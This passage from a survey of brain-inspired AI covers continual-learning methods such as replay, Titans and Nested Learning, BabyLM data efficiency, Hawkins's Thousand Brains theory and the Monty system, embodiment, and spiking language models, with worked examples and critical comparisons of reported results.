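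The method does worse if the orders arrive in reverse. After learning that a coffee and a cake cost $6, the unit has the weights (3, 3), both with an importance of 1. It then learns that a coffee costs $2. With λ = 1 it settles at (2.5, 3), which gets both bills wrong. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it penalizes any change to the cake weight, even one that would offset the lower coffee price.

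Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. It kept far more of its earlier skills than a network without protection against forgetting, but it scored lower than ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

Generative replay, which Hanul Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second network to imitate the old examples. The previous version of the main network labels these imitations, and the software mixes them with the new data, without storing old examples or protecting old weights. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias compared these methods by teaching networks the ten handwritten digits, two digits at a time. At the end the network had to recognise all ten without being told which pair an image came from. Elastic weight consolidation scored about 20%, the same as no protection, because the network recognised only the last two digits.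 Generative replay scored about 91%. The method is much harder to apply to photographs, because flaws in the imitations accumulate as the system learns from its own output.

Developers of language models can use a simpler form of replay, since they usually still have the old data. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training models on new text with some of the old text mixed in. With 5% old text for new English data, or 25% for German, and a suitable schedule for the size of the training steps, the models did about as well as models retrained from scratch on all the data. Mixing in old data is now a common way to update a model, and is probably the clearest practical success of the principle behind complementary learning systems, although engineers could easily have arrived at it without studying the hippocampus.

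### Replay for planning

Besides replaying past experience, a rat's hippocampus can produce sequences that trace possible routes to a known goal before the rat sets off, including routes around a new barrier. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning model based on this idea. The team, led by Wolfgang Maass at Graz University of Technology, extended a planner described in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* (Stöckl, Yang and Maass, 2024).

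The model learns a cognitive map, in which each state is a list of numbers and each action shifts that list in a consistent direction. If s is the current state and a is an action, the predicted next state is

ŝ = s + Va

where the matrix V holds the learned shifts. A second matrix, W, works in reverse and scores the actions that would lead towards a goal s*:

scores = W(s* − s) + noise

On a flat map, if the goal lies three steps to the right and one step up, "right" scores 3 and "up" scores 1. The model simulates the highest-scoring action, adds the predicted shift to its current position, and scores the actions again from there. Noise leads it to try different routes. The model learns using only local rules, without backpropagation.

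Lin and colleagues tested the model on three tasks.

- **Moving through a two-dimensional arena.** The model never visited one quarter of the arena during training, but its imagined routes could still cross it. When the researchers added a signal that pushed routes away from obstacles, the routes resembled those recorded from rats.
- **Finding short paths through an abstract network of states.** With 32 states, most of its paths were as short as possible or close to it. Standard search programs always found the best paths, but they examined many more states and had to plan again when the goal changed.
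- **Taking apart a silhouette made of blocks.** After training on shapes made of five blocks, the model could take apart shapes made of eight with a nearly perfect success rate. It clearly beat a deep reinforcement learning agent when each could make fewer than 20 attempts. It could also build shapes, because adding a block is the reverse of removing one.

The silhouette result is the most interesting because the model had never seen the test shapes. But the researchers gave it a representation that already described shapes by their parts, and finding a good representation is often the hardest part of a new problem. The model also loses some accuracy on larger networks of states, and it needs more noise to escape from a U-shaped obstacle. Graz University of Technology (2026) presents the model as a possible planner for robots and other low-power devices, not as a rival to large language models.

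### Titans and Nested Learning

After training, a transformer's attention takes in every new token, while its weights never change. Two designs from Google add memory that updates at rates between these two.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a small network whose weights keep changing as the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory network M tries to produce the value from the key. The larger its error, the more "surprising" the token is and the more the memory changes:

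S_t = η_t S_(t−1) − θ_t ∇‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + S_t

The slope ∇ measures the current surprise, and η_t carries over some of the recent surprise, so the memory also stores what follows a surprising event. The step size is θ_t, and α_t controls forgetting. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, and the key and value are always 1. With θ_t = 0.25 and no carry-over or forgetting, the memory goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, changing less each time because each repetition is less surprising.

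The largest Titans models had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. The best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best competing model that combined attention with a compressed memory. In an ablation of the memory network, the forgetting mechanism contributed more than any other component, which fits the view that a useful memory has to discard information.

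Later tests were less favourable. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt the design at a small scale because Google hadn't released the code. The memory module improved the results, but the full model didn't always beat ordinary baselines. With the rest of the model frozen and only the memory learning from new text, accuracy stayed almost the same for 50 passes through the data and then slowly fell. *On Memory* (2025) tested Titans-style memory in models that predict the next frame of a video. These models did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality, perhaps because recent frames are more useful than surprising ones for this task.

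Titans also doesn't learn permanently. *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on a later design of the same kind, notes that skills typically don't carry over once the memory is cleared, and uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training".

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposed a wider range of learning speeds. Its model, Hope, combines a Titans-like memory that helps to set its own learning rule with a chain of small networks that update at different intervals. The fast networks adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones retain what they learn. Hope thus applies to learning the kind of timescale hierarchy that HRM used in processing. The paper compares this hierarchy to brain waves of different frequencies, but the resemblance is loose. The design also leaves out replay during sleep, the central mechanism of complementary learning systems.

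With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0% on a similar set of tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer and 56.8% for Titans. Removing the chain of networks lowered the reasoning score by 0.8 points, so the chain accounts for only a small part of the gain over the transformer. The next table gives accuracy at finding information in a text of about 16,000 tokens. One version of Hope keeps ordinary attention and the other replaces it with the compressed memory.

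| Information to find | Transformer | Hope with attention | Hope without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| A long identifying code | 40.8% | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| One line among many similar ones | 61.4% | 60.8% | 14.8% |

A compressed memory can evidently hold a single striking fact, but it is a poor substitute for attention when there are many similar details. Adding the slower memories to attention made little difference on the two harder tasks.

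The tests of continual learning were more encouraging. Behrouz and colleagues converted versions of Meta's Llama 3, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, to the Hope design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The controls were the same models with the same extra training but the original design. Hope did better than the controls and elastic weight consolidation at learning to sort text into up to 150 categories, which were added over time. In another test, the models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the prompt. When the languages came one after the other, the control lost most of its ability, while a Hope model with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the control's results from learning each language separately. Behrouz and colleagues state that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because any network with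 limited capacity has to forget something.

Neither paper reports being used in Gemini, Google's leading model. Large developers publish too little about their designs for outsiders to rule this out, but the public evidence for both so far comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Can a deployed model learn?

Zador and colleagues argue that AI systems can't learn from experience after deployment. A physician improves with every patient, they write, whereas a model stays frozen until its developer trains a successor. They acknowledge that models can now search documents, use tools and read millions of tokens at once, but they call these workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning". Fine-tuning (further training on a new task) changes the weights, but they object that it damages older knowledge and has to happen offline.

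A model with fixed weights does not learn after training, but the system around it can. In *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), a language model ran 225 machine-learning trials, in series of 15. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When the model had a memory of earlier trials, the best AUC in a series rose by about 0.05 on average, to about 0.94, compared with a rise of 0.011 without one. The advantage appeared by the fifth trial and lasted to the end. The result may not hold for other models and tasks, but a system that does better because of what it tried earlier is learning in the ordinary sense of the word. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also jumped when software preserved its reasoning between requests, which suggests that memory outside the weights can improve performance substantially.

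Developers can also retrain a deployed model quickly. In 2025 the makers of the coding tool Cursor said they trained its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accepted and had a new version ready roughly every two hours. Further training doesn't always do much damage to a model's older skills either. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning harmed those skills much less than ordinary fine-tuning did, for the same improvement on the new task.

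An important part of the objection remains. Notes work well for facts and for lessons that fit in a few sentences, but many skills take long practice and are hard to write down. A model also has to find the right note when it needs it, and 15 trials are very little experience compared with a career. Frequent retraining works best when millions of users supply feedback on the same narrow task. A model that spends a year in one company's accounts department has no equally good way to turn its experience into better judgement. Even so, the evidence doesn't yet show that lasting memory has to be in the weights.

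### How much data do people and models need?

A child hears on the order of 100 million words by about age 12. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models learn from a human-scale amount of text. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). The 2025 round was the first to also limit repetition, to about ten passes through the text (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The organisers' 100-million-word collection includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles.

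In BabyLM, ordinary engineering did better than imitating how children learn. The most common approach was curriculum learning, which usually presents easier material first, as parents and schools do, but the best entries changed the architecture or the training objective. The winners included a mixture-of-experts model and a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words over several rounds. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track also filled in hidden words, and changed which ones it hid during training. HRM-Text, which had a small training set, likewise gained most from changes to its objective and attention mask. One BabyLM winner learned a little more like a child does, through reinforcement from interaction with a larger model.

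A participant in the 2024 round was more favourable in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, writing that some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning. That may be true of particular techniques, but none has nearly closed the gap. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the circuits for this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, whereas people manage it with far fewer words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 round, which adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

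The ratio of 100,000 exaggerates the difference, though. Evolution gives a child's brain a head start, while most networks begin with random weights. Models also learn more facts, as Hinton noted. In 2020 Yian Zhang and colleagues found that language models picked up most of the grammar they tested from 10 to 100 million words, but needed billions for common-sense knowledge. Much of the extra text therefore goes towards knowledge that a 12-year-old doesn't have, or has learned by other means.

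Children also see and touch the world. Zador and colleagues point out that a child has spent months picking things up before learning the word "heavy". Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10^14 bytes of visual data, about twice as much as Llama 3.1's training text at four bytes per token. But most of those bytes are redundant, because one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind still learn to speak well, so vision can't account for most of the gap in language. Adding pictures to models' training data hasn't helped much either. No entry in BabyLM's 2024 image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines, and these models remained hard to train in 2025. But unlike a child, who can pick up an object and turn it over, a model that receives captioned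 photographs has no control over what it sees next.

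## Cortical columns and learning through movement

The inventor and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins thinks the whole neocortex learns much as a child learns about a toy, by moving a sensor over things and keeping track of where the sensor is. He combines this with an older idea, that the neocortex repeats one small circuit many thousands of times. If both ideas are right, engineers could work out that circuit once and copy it.

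### One circuit or many?

In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle described recordings from the touch area of the cat's cortex. When an electrode went straight down, the cells along its path tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. When it moved sideways, the response changed abruptly about every half millimetre. Mountcastle called these vertical groups columns. In 1978 he proposed that columns do the same kind of processing everywhere in the neocortex, and that areas differ only in their inputs and outputs. *The life of the cortical column* quotes his remark that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". Part of his evidence was a count of about 110 neurons in each narrow cylinder of tissue, regardless of area.

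Experiments on ferrets give the idea some support. In 2000 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported rerouting signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells in the auditory cortex became sensitive to the angle of lines, and the ferrets could use these cells to see, although the map of angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

The anatomy is less uniform than Mountcastle thought. The primary visual cortex of primates has about 270 neurons per cylinder of cortex. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that later work hasn't supported a standard minicolumn, the thin string of cells that he took as the basic unit. In monkeys, for example, some pyramidal cells have more complex branches in V2 than in V1, and still more complex branches in areas further forward. The usual six layers are disrupted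 in many areas, according to *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*. Columns also lack visible edges. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* describes cells with 90% of their synapses on neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre from the minicolumn.

Groups of cells with a shared preference occur in many mammals, in motor and association areas as well as sensory ones (*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* lists examples). Their function is less clear. Some squirrel monkeys have columns that favour one eye or the other, while others barely have them, with no obvious difference in how well they see.

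These findings are evidence against the cortex repeating one exact circuit, but areas with different cells could still use the same method. The transformer is arguably better evidence that a uniform design can be general than cortical anatomy is, although nobody derived its design from a cortical column. It repeats one kind of block with different weights, and developers use it for text, images, sound and robot control.

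### Numenta and Vicarious

Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build machines based on Mountcastle's idea. Its first technology was hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). Early versions stacked several levels of abstraction, but by about 2010 Numenta was concentrating on a single level that learns sequences.

A typical HTM network has 2,048 minicolumns of 32 cells each, and every input activates 40 of the minicolumns. Each cell's dendrites learn to recognise the activity that usually comes just before the cell fires. If the dendrites of some cells in an active minicolumn have just detected such activity, only those cells fire. Otherwise all 32 fire, which marks the input as unexpected. If a network has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, C activates the same minicolumns in both but different cells within them, so the network can predict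 D after A-B-C and Y after X-B-C. With one cell active in each of 40 minicolumns, the network can represent the same input in 32^40 (about 10^60) ways. HTM gets its context from earlier inputs, without top-down feedback, and learns continuously with a local rule.

HTM worked quite well on streams of numbers. In 2016 Numenta's researchers used it to predict taxi demand in New York. It was about as accurate as a standard recurrent network trained by backpropagation, and it adapted faster when they altered the daily pattern. It also did well at spotting unusual readings from servers and machines, though mainly on a benchmark Numenta had built. In 2021 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticised that benchmark and several others because many of the anomalies in them were trivial to find or mislabelled. HTM never became competitive on large image or language tasks. Numenta later applied some of its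 ideas, such as sparse activity, to ordinary deep networks, and in 2023 it launched a product for running transformers efficiently on standard processors.

Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left to co-found Vicarious in 2010. Its recursive cortical network represented a letter as a hierarchy of parts, such as corners made of edges. Each edge could shift a little, and sideways connections made neighbouring edges shift together so the outline didn't break. An upward pass through the network produced candidate letters. A downward pass then compared each candidate with the image and determined which letter was in front where two overlapped.

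In 2017 Vicarious reported in *Science* that the network could solve 66.6% of reCAPTCHA puzzles, the distorted words that websites used to keep out automated programs, after learning from about five examples of each character. An ordinary convolutional network solved 89.9%, but it needed 2.3 million training images, and its accuracy fell to 38.4% when the researchers spaced the letters 15% further apart. This is one of the best demonstrations that brain-inspired structure can reduce the training data a system needs and make it more robust.

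But the method didn't spread far beyond letters and other simple shapes. Vicarious turned to warehouse robots, and Alphabet bought it in 2022 for about $100 million, well below what investors had put in. Both companies' histories show that an early advantage on a narrow task is a poor predictor of results on broader ones, where general methods with more data have tended to catch up. The approach could still work, since both companies had far less money than today's leading laboratories.

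### The Thousand Brains theory

Hawkins's next theory began with a question about touch. A person touching a mug can anticipate what their finger will feel if it slides upwards, so the brain must know where the finger is on the mug. In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure*, Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) proposed that each column learns complete objects by combining what it senses with where on the object it senses it, although they acknowledged that assigning any function to columns was controversial.

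In the theory, a column receives input from one small patch of skin or retina, along with signals about how that patch is moving. It stores each feature at a location in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object. The handle of a mug therefore keeps the same coordinates when the mug is upside down. Hawkins suggests that columns track location with cells like grid cells, which lie near the hippocampus and track an animal's position in a room. Thousands of columns each have their own model of the mug, which gives the theory its name. They use long sideways connections to vote on what they are sensing.

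The theory's developers extended it to the connections between cortical areas in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025), first titled *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*. The paper lists connections that don't fit the classical visual hierarchy. For example, the primary areas for sight, hearing and touch connect to one another in both directions. Like the shallow brain hypothesis, the paper also emphasizes the direct links between areas at every level and structures beneath the cortex. As far as anyone knows, these links include signals from every column to parts of the brain that control movement. The paper calls this arrangement a heterarchy because areas work both in sequence and in parallel.

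Hawkins and colleagues also propose that the levels joined by an upward connection both represent whole objects, and that the connection attaches one object to another, such as a wheel to a bicycle or a logo to a mug. In the classical view, upward connections instead combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. The proposed hierarchy is one of parts and wholes, and it needs far fewer levels than a convolutional network.

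The thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, would handle rotation. When you tilt your head, the image of this page tilts on your retina, but you can still read it. In the proposal, each relay cell receives several inputs and passes on only one, and a signal from the cortex selects which. If six inputs form a ring, each relay cell switches to the next input around the ring for a 60-degree turn.

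The evidence for this is mixed. In 1999 Michel Sauvan and Esther Peterhans found cells in monkeys' visual cortex, some as early as V1, that kept responding to the same edge in the world when the monkey was tilted. This would be expected if the brain corrects for rotation early in visual processing. But *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) found little sign that rotating an object changes activity in the IT cortex in a consistent way, and no more than in the raw pixels of the images. That study tests the theory only indirectly, because the theory assigns orientation to particular cells in the deepest layer of the cortex.

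Evidence from brain damage is a bigger problem for the claim that even V1 represents whole objects. A patient known as D.F. could no longer recognise objects by their shape after carbon monoxide poisoning damaged later visual areas, although most of V1 was intact. If every column in V1 had its own models of objects, more of this ability should have survived. D.F. could still turn a card to fit through a slot, which is easier to reconcile with the theory's parallel routes to movement.

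### How Monty recognises a mug

The Thousand Brains Project, which started inside Numenta and later became a separate non-profit, has turned the theory into a program called Monty, after Mountcastle. The project's *2025/12* (2025) traces its development since 2021. Monty implements the proposed algorithm, but represents each column as a "learning module" written in ordinary code rather than as a circuit of simulated neurons.

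Monty's sensor examines one small patch of a surface at a time. For each patch, it reports the location, the direction the surface faces, how it curves and what colour it is. A module compares these reports with its stored objects and maintains a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation R, a location ℓ on that object and a score. When the sensor moves by d, every hypothesis updates its location:

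ℓ ← ℓ + R⁻¹d

The factor R⁻¹ converts a movement in the room into a movement on the object. For example, moving the sensor up takes it towards the rim of a mug if the mug is upright, but around the mug if the mug is lying on its side.

Suppose the sensor first touches a curved wall, which fits three hypotheses equally well. It then moves up 5 cm and finds a rim. The table uses a simplified score of one point for each match or mismatch.

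| Hypothesis | Score after first touch | Expected 5 cm higher | Score after finding a rim | Score after a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright mug | 1 | Rim | 2 | 3 |
| Mug on its side | 1 | Handle | 0 | 0 |
| Tall vase | 1 | More wall | 0 | 0 |

The vote in the last column comes from a second module, whose sensor is touching the handle. That module works out where the first sensor should be by shifting its own hypothesised location by the distance between the two sensors. The vote counts only if the result agrees with the first module's location. Two sensors that have each found part of a mug therefore support each other only if the parts are in the right arrangement.

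Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead. If two are close, it can move the sensor to the place where they differ most, such as where a mug would have a handle and a soup can wouldn't. If even the best hypothesis stops gaining points, Monty generates new ones. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (Goria, 2026) compares this to the burst of activity that signals a surprise in Hawkins's earlier theory.

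### Monty's results

In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty on simulations of 77 household objects. They trained it on each object in 14 rotations, giving it the object's name and exact rotation.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar rotations, noisy sensor | 95.1% | 3° |
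| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, noisy sensor | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty copes well with changes in colour because a wrong colour, unlike a wrong surface direction, never lowers a hypothesis's score. Adding more voting modules greatly reduced the number of steps Monty needed and left accuracy about the same. Choosing movements to separate the leading hypotheses helped much less. Compared with following the object's curves, it raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28.

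The comparison models were vision transformers that received a whole image, including depth. After one view of each object, Monty recognised about 50% of objects at new rotations, while a transformer trained from scratch recognised about 30%. A transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs learned to identify the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at estimating their rotation. Monty also used about 34,000 times less computation in training than the transformer trained from scratch, and 528 million times less than the pretrained one.

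The larger ratio includes the computation for learning from all 14 million photographs, which a developer does once and can reuse for many tasks. Fine-tuning alone would still have taken roughly 11,000 times as much computation as Monty. But Monty's code already works out surface directions and curvature and has a built-in assumption that the world consists of rigid objects in three-dimensional space, all of which a transformer has to learn. As with AXIOM's arcade games, the result mostly shows how much a suitable inductive bias can reduce the learning required.

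When the objects arrived one at a time, Monty retained nearly all of them, while the transformer forgot. The task is easier for Monty because it stores each object separately and has little to overwrite. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty isn't simply using more memory, since it ends up with about 4 million stored numbers and the transformer has 86 million. That is a reasonable point, but they didn't give the transformer replay, the usual remedy for forgetting. Separate storage also has a drawback, which is that the computation needed to recognise something grows in proportion to the number of known objects. With 30,000 objects, each recognition would take about 390 times as much computation as with 77.

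The Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert* announced that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". The paper is more careful and says it doesn't aim to show that Monty is better than all other learning systems.

Monty was still at an early stage in 2026. The Thousand Brains Project's quarterly review, *2026/04* (2026), lists progress on objects made of other objects and a working prototype in a new physics simulator. The team has also tried Monty on medical ultrasound, where an operator moves a probe over the body, but in *Improve Monty's Performance on Ultrasound* they still ask for outside help with learning and recognising objects in real images.

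Goria, who works outside the project, extended Monty to moving objects in November. In one test, four simulated boxes looked identical but had a hidden weight in different places. Ordinary Monty could only guess, and was right 25% of the time. When Goria added the laws of motion to its hypotheses, it identified 79% of the boxes after three throws. A separate physics program did about as well, at 84%, provided it rechecked Monty's hypotheses after every throw. The gain evidently came from using motion to test hypotheses, and didn't depend on building the physics into the module.

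### Does intelligence need a body?

Monty can move its sensor but can't yet pick anything up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easy to make computers do things that people find hard, such as playing chess, but very hard to make them do things that people find easy, such as walking. He argued that this is because evolution has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Today's models partly fit this pattern, since they can prove famous theorems but still miscount objects in a picture.

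In 2023 Anthony Zador and many co-authors, including Hawkins and Yann LeCun, proposed an "embodied Turing test" based on the same idea. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if it can pass for a person in conversation, which language models can now do in short chats. To pass the embodied version, an artificial animal must match the skills of a living one. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump between trees. Zador's group argued that engineers should build these skills first because they are the foundation of human intelligence.

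This would be a demanding test of robotics but a poor test of general intelligence. Building an excellent dam would not show that a machine can add, and a machine could do every intellectual job that people do and still fail to build one. The argument about foundations has also weakened, because AI has reached advanced mathematics without first matching a squirrel's abilities.

Zador and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2026, that "AI cannot interact with the physical world". Their examples of what it cannot do include clearing a dinner table and washing the dishes, or making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. The general claim is no longer true. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot in homes it had never seen, where it put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms. Its controller was a model trained first on images and text, then on about 400 hours of household work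 by similar robots and much more data from other robots and the web. Later that year, the company let a newer model practise and learn from its mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, this more than doubled the work the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures.

Driverless cars offer evidence on a much larger scale. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of over 270 million miles without a driver, which found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in comparable conditions. The company was giving more than half a million rides a week. But that month California banned the cars from freeways, after several drove into a section closed for construction and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said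 nobody was hurt.

The ban supports a narrower version of the claim, that AI is still unreliable in unusual physical situations. Driving is also physically simple, since a car only has to steer, speed up and slow down without touching anything. Cooking involves slippery and fragile things, and a robot that usually succeeds at it would still break many eggs.

Zador and colleagues also think engineers should design a robot's body and controller together, as evolution did. Springy tendons store energy and reduce the work the brain has to do. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre. Most robots are rigid and have a much poorer sense of touch. Better bodies would probably help with delicate work, but Physical Intelligence's robots do household jobs with stiff arms and simple grippers, so robots don't need animal-like bodies to have useful physical skills.

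A separate question is whether a mind needs to act to learn. Leadholm and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement carried the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal visually guided behavior, such as putting out its paws as it approached a surface.

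But children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that can leave them unable to crawl or walk, generally develop normal intelligence. They can still look around, handle some things and ask for others, so they have a good deal of control over what they experience. An AI agent has no body, but it also has some of this control when it writes a program, runs it and reads the error message.

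## Spikes, chips and simulated brains

A battery-powered robot needs a computer that uses very little power, and an animal's brain is the obvious model. Some engineers therefore copy the brain's hardware, including neurons that communicate by spikes. A few research projects have tried to simulate a whole brain. In a survey of the field, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) list sparse, spike-based communication among the design principles for AGI.

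### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual unit of a spiking neural network is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage rises with its input and gradually leaks away. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BiSpikCLM*, write it as

U_t = I_t + βU_(t−1) − θS_(t−1)

where U_t is the voltage at step t, I_t is the input, β is the share of the voltage that survives from one step to the next, and θ is the threshold. S_t is 1, a spike, if U_t has reached the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The last term lowers the voltage after each spike.

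The table shows a run with β = 0.5, θ = 1 and a constant input of 0.6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Spike | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

After its first spike, the neuron fires every fourth step. With an input of 0.4, its voltage would rise towards 0.8 and the neuron would never fire.

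### Why spikes are hard to train

Backpropagation depends on how much a unit's output changes when a weight changes slightly. For a spiking neuron, that change is nearly always zero. Raising the input in the table from 0.6 to 0.601 changes every voltage but none of the spikes. Exactly at the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope there is infinite, which is no more useful than a slope of zero.

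Surrogate gradients get around this. The network still produces real spikes when it processes an example, but during the backward pass the software replaces the true slope with that of a smooth curve. Friedemann Zenke and Surya Ganguli used this one in 2018:

slope = 1 / (1 + k|U − θ|)²

With k = 10, the slope is 0.35 at step 6, when the neuron almost fired, and 0.01 at step 4, when it was far from firing. Training therefore mostly adjusts neurons that were close to the threshold, where a small change could add or remove a spike. The slope is fictitious, but it points in a useful direction often enough for the network to learn. The main drawback is that the software has to store the voltages at every time step and work back through all of them.

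The alternative is to train an ordinary network and then convert each unit's output into spikes. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Spike-driven Large Language Model* that conversion avoids having to train a spiking network, but usually needs many time steps, which use energy. If a neuron represents its output by the number of spikes it fires, an output of 100 takes 100 spikes. Writing 100 in binary, as 1100100, takes only three spikes in seven steps, but the receiving unit has to treat the first spike as worth 64 and the last as worth 4. This is a sensible method for a chip, but neurons aren't known to do anything like it.

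### How much of a spiking language model spikes?

The best-known spiking language models come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They began with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer trained on 18 trillion tokens, replaced most of its attention with kinds that need less computation, and trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a newer model, Qwen3-4B, with only 14 billion tokens of further training.

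| Model | Weights | Form of the spikes | Test | Score | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | Rounded counts | MMLU | 65.8% | 74.2% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 76 billion, 12 billion active | Rounded counts | MMLU | 73.6% | 75.3% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | Bits of 8-bit numbers | MMLU | 69.0% | 73.1% (Qwen3-4B) |
| BiSpikCLM | 1.3 billion | All-or-nothing spikes | Commonsense reasoning | 42.2% | 49.7% (OPT-1.3B) |

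The three SpikingBrain scores come from versions that don't use spikes. In the 2025 models, adding spikes and rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered the average score on a set of tests by one to two percentage points. The models' neurons have no leak. The software divides each activation by a threshold based on the average size of the activations, then rounds the result to a whole number. Most engineers would call this quantisation, which means storing numbers less precisely. The results remain ordinary integers on a graphics chip and would become spikes only on hardware built for spikes.

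The 7-billion-weight model can start answering a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster than Qwen2.5, according to an extrapolation from shorter prompts. The speedup comes from attention that needs less computation, not from spikes.

The team also estimates that spikes would cut the energy for arithmetic by 97.7%. A 16-bit multiplication and addition takes about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), an 8-bit one takes 0.23, and the average of 1.13 spikes per activation would take 0.034. Switching to 8-bit numbers, which any modern AI chip can do, therefore saves 85% without spikes. Spikes would then reduce the remaining energy by a factor of nearly seven, assuming idealised hardware and ignoring most of the energy needed to move data.

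For SpikingBrain2.0, the researchers designed a spiking circuit and simulated it in detail. It used 46.5% less power than their ordinary 8-bit circuit. However, it reads each number one bit at a time, so it may take longer to do the same calculation, and the energy saving could be smaller than the power saving. The version for graphics chips uses no spikes.

BiSpikCLM is much closer to a real spiking network. Its neurons follow the leaky equation above, and its attention also works with spikes. Guo and colleagues trained it on 10 billion tokens to imitate an ordinary model. They estimate that it needs about a tenth of the energy of OPT-1.3B, a 2022 model from Meta, but it scored 7.5 points lower. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026), Zhao, Omidi and colleagues let each neuron spike at most once in a time window, so the timing of the spike carries the information.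 Their largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, did about as well as ordinary models at understanding language but clearly worse at predicting text. They estimated its energy use from the number of spikes.

An earlier model, SpikeLLM, had up to 70 billion weights, but *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) points out that it kept ordinary attention and other non-spiking parts. Xu and colleagues converted existing models with up to 14 billion weights to spikes of 1, 0 or −1, and matched the accuracy of good 4-bit versions. In general, the more neuron-like the spikes, the smaller and weaker the language model has been. Spikes have also lowered scores slightly in the direct comparisons, so the case for using them in language models depends on their saving energy.

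### How event-driven chips save energy

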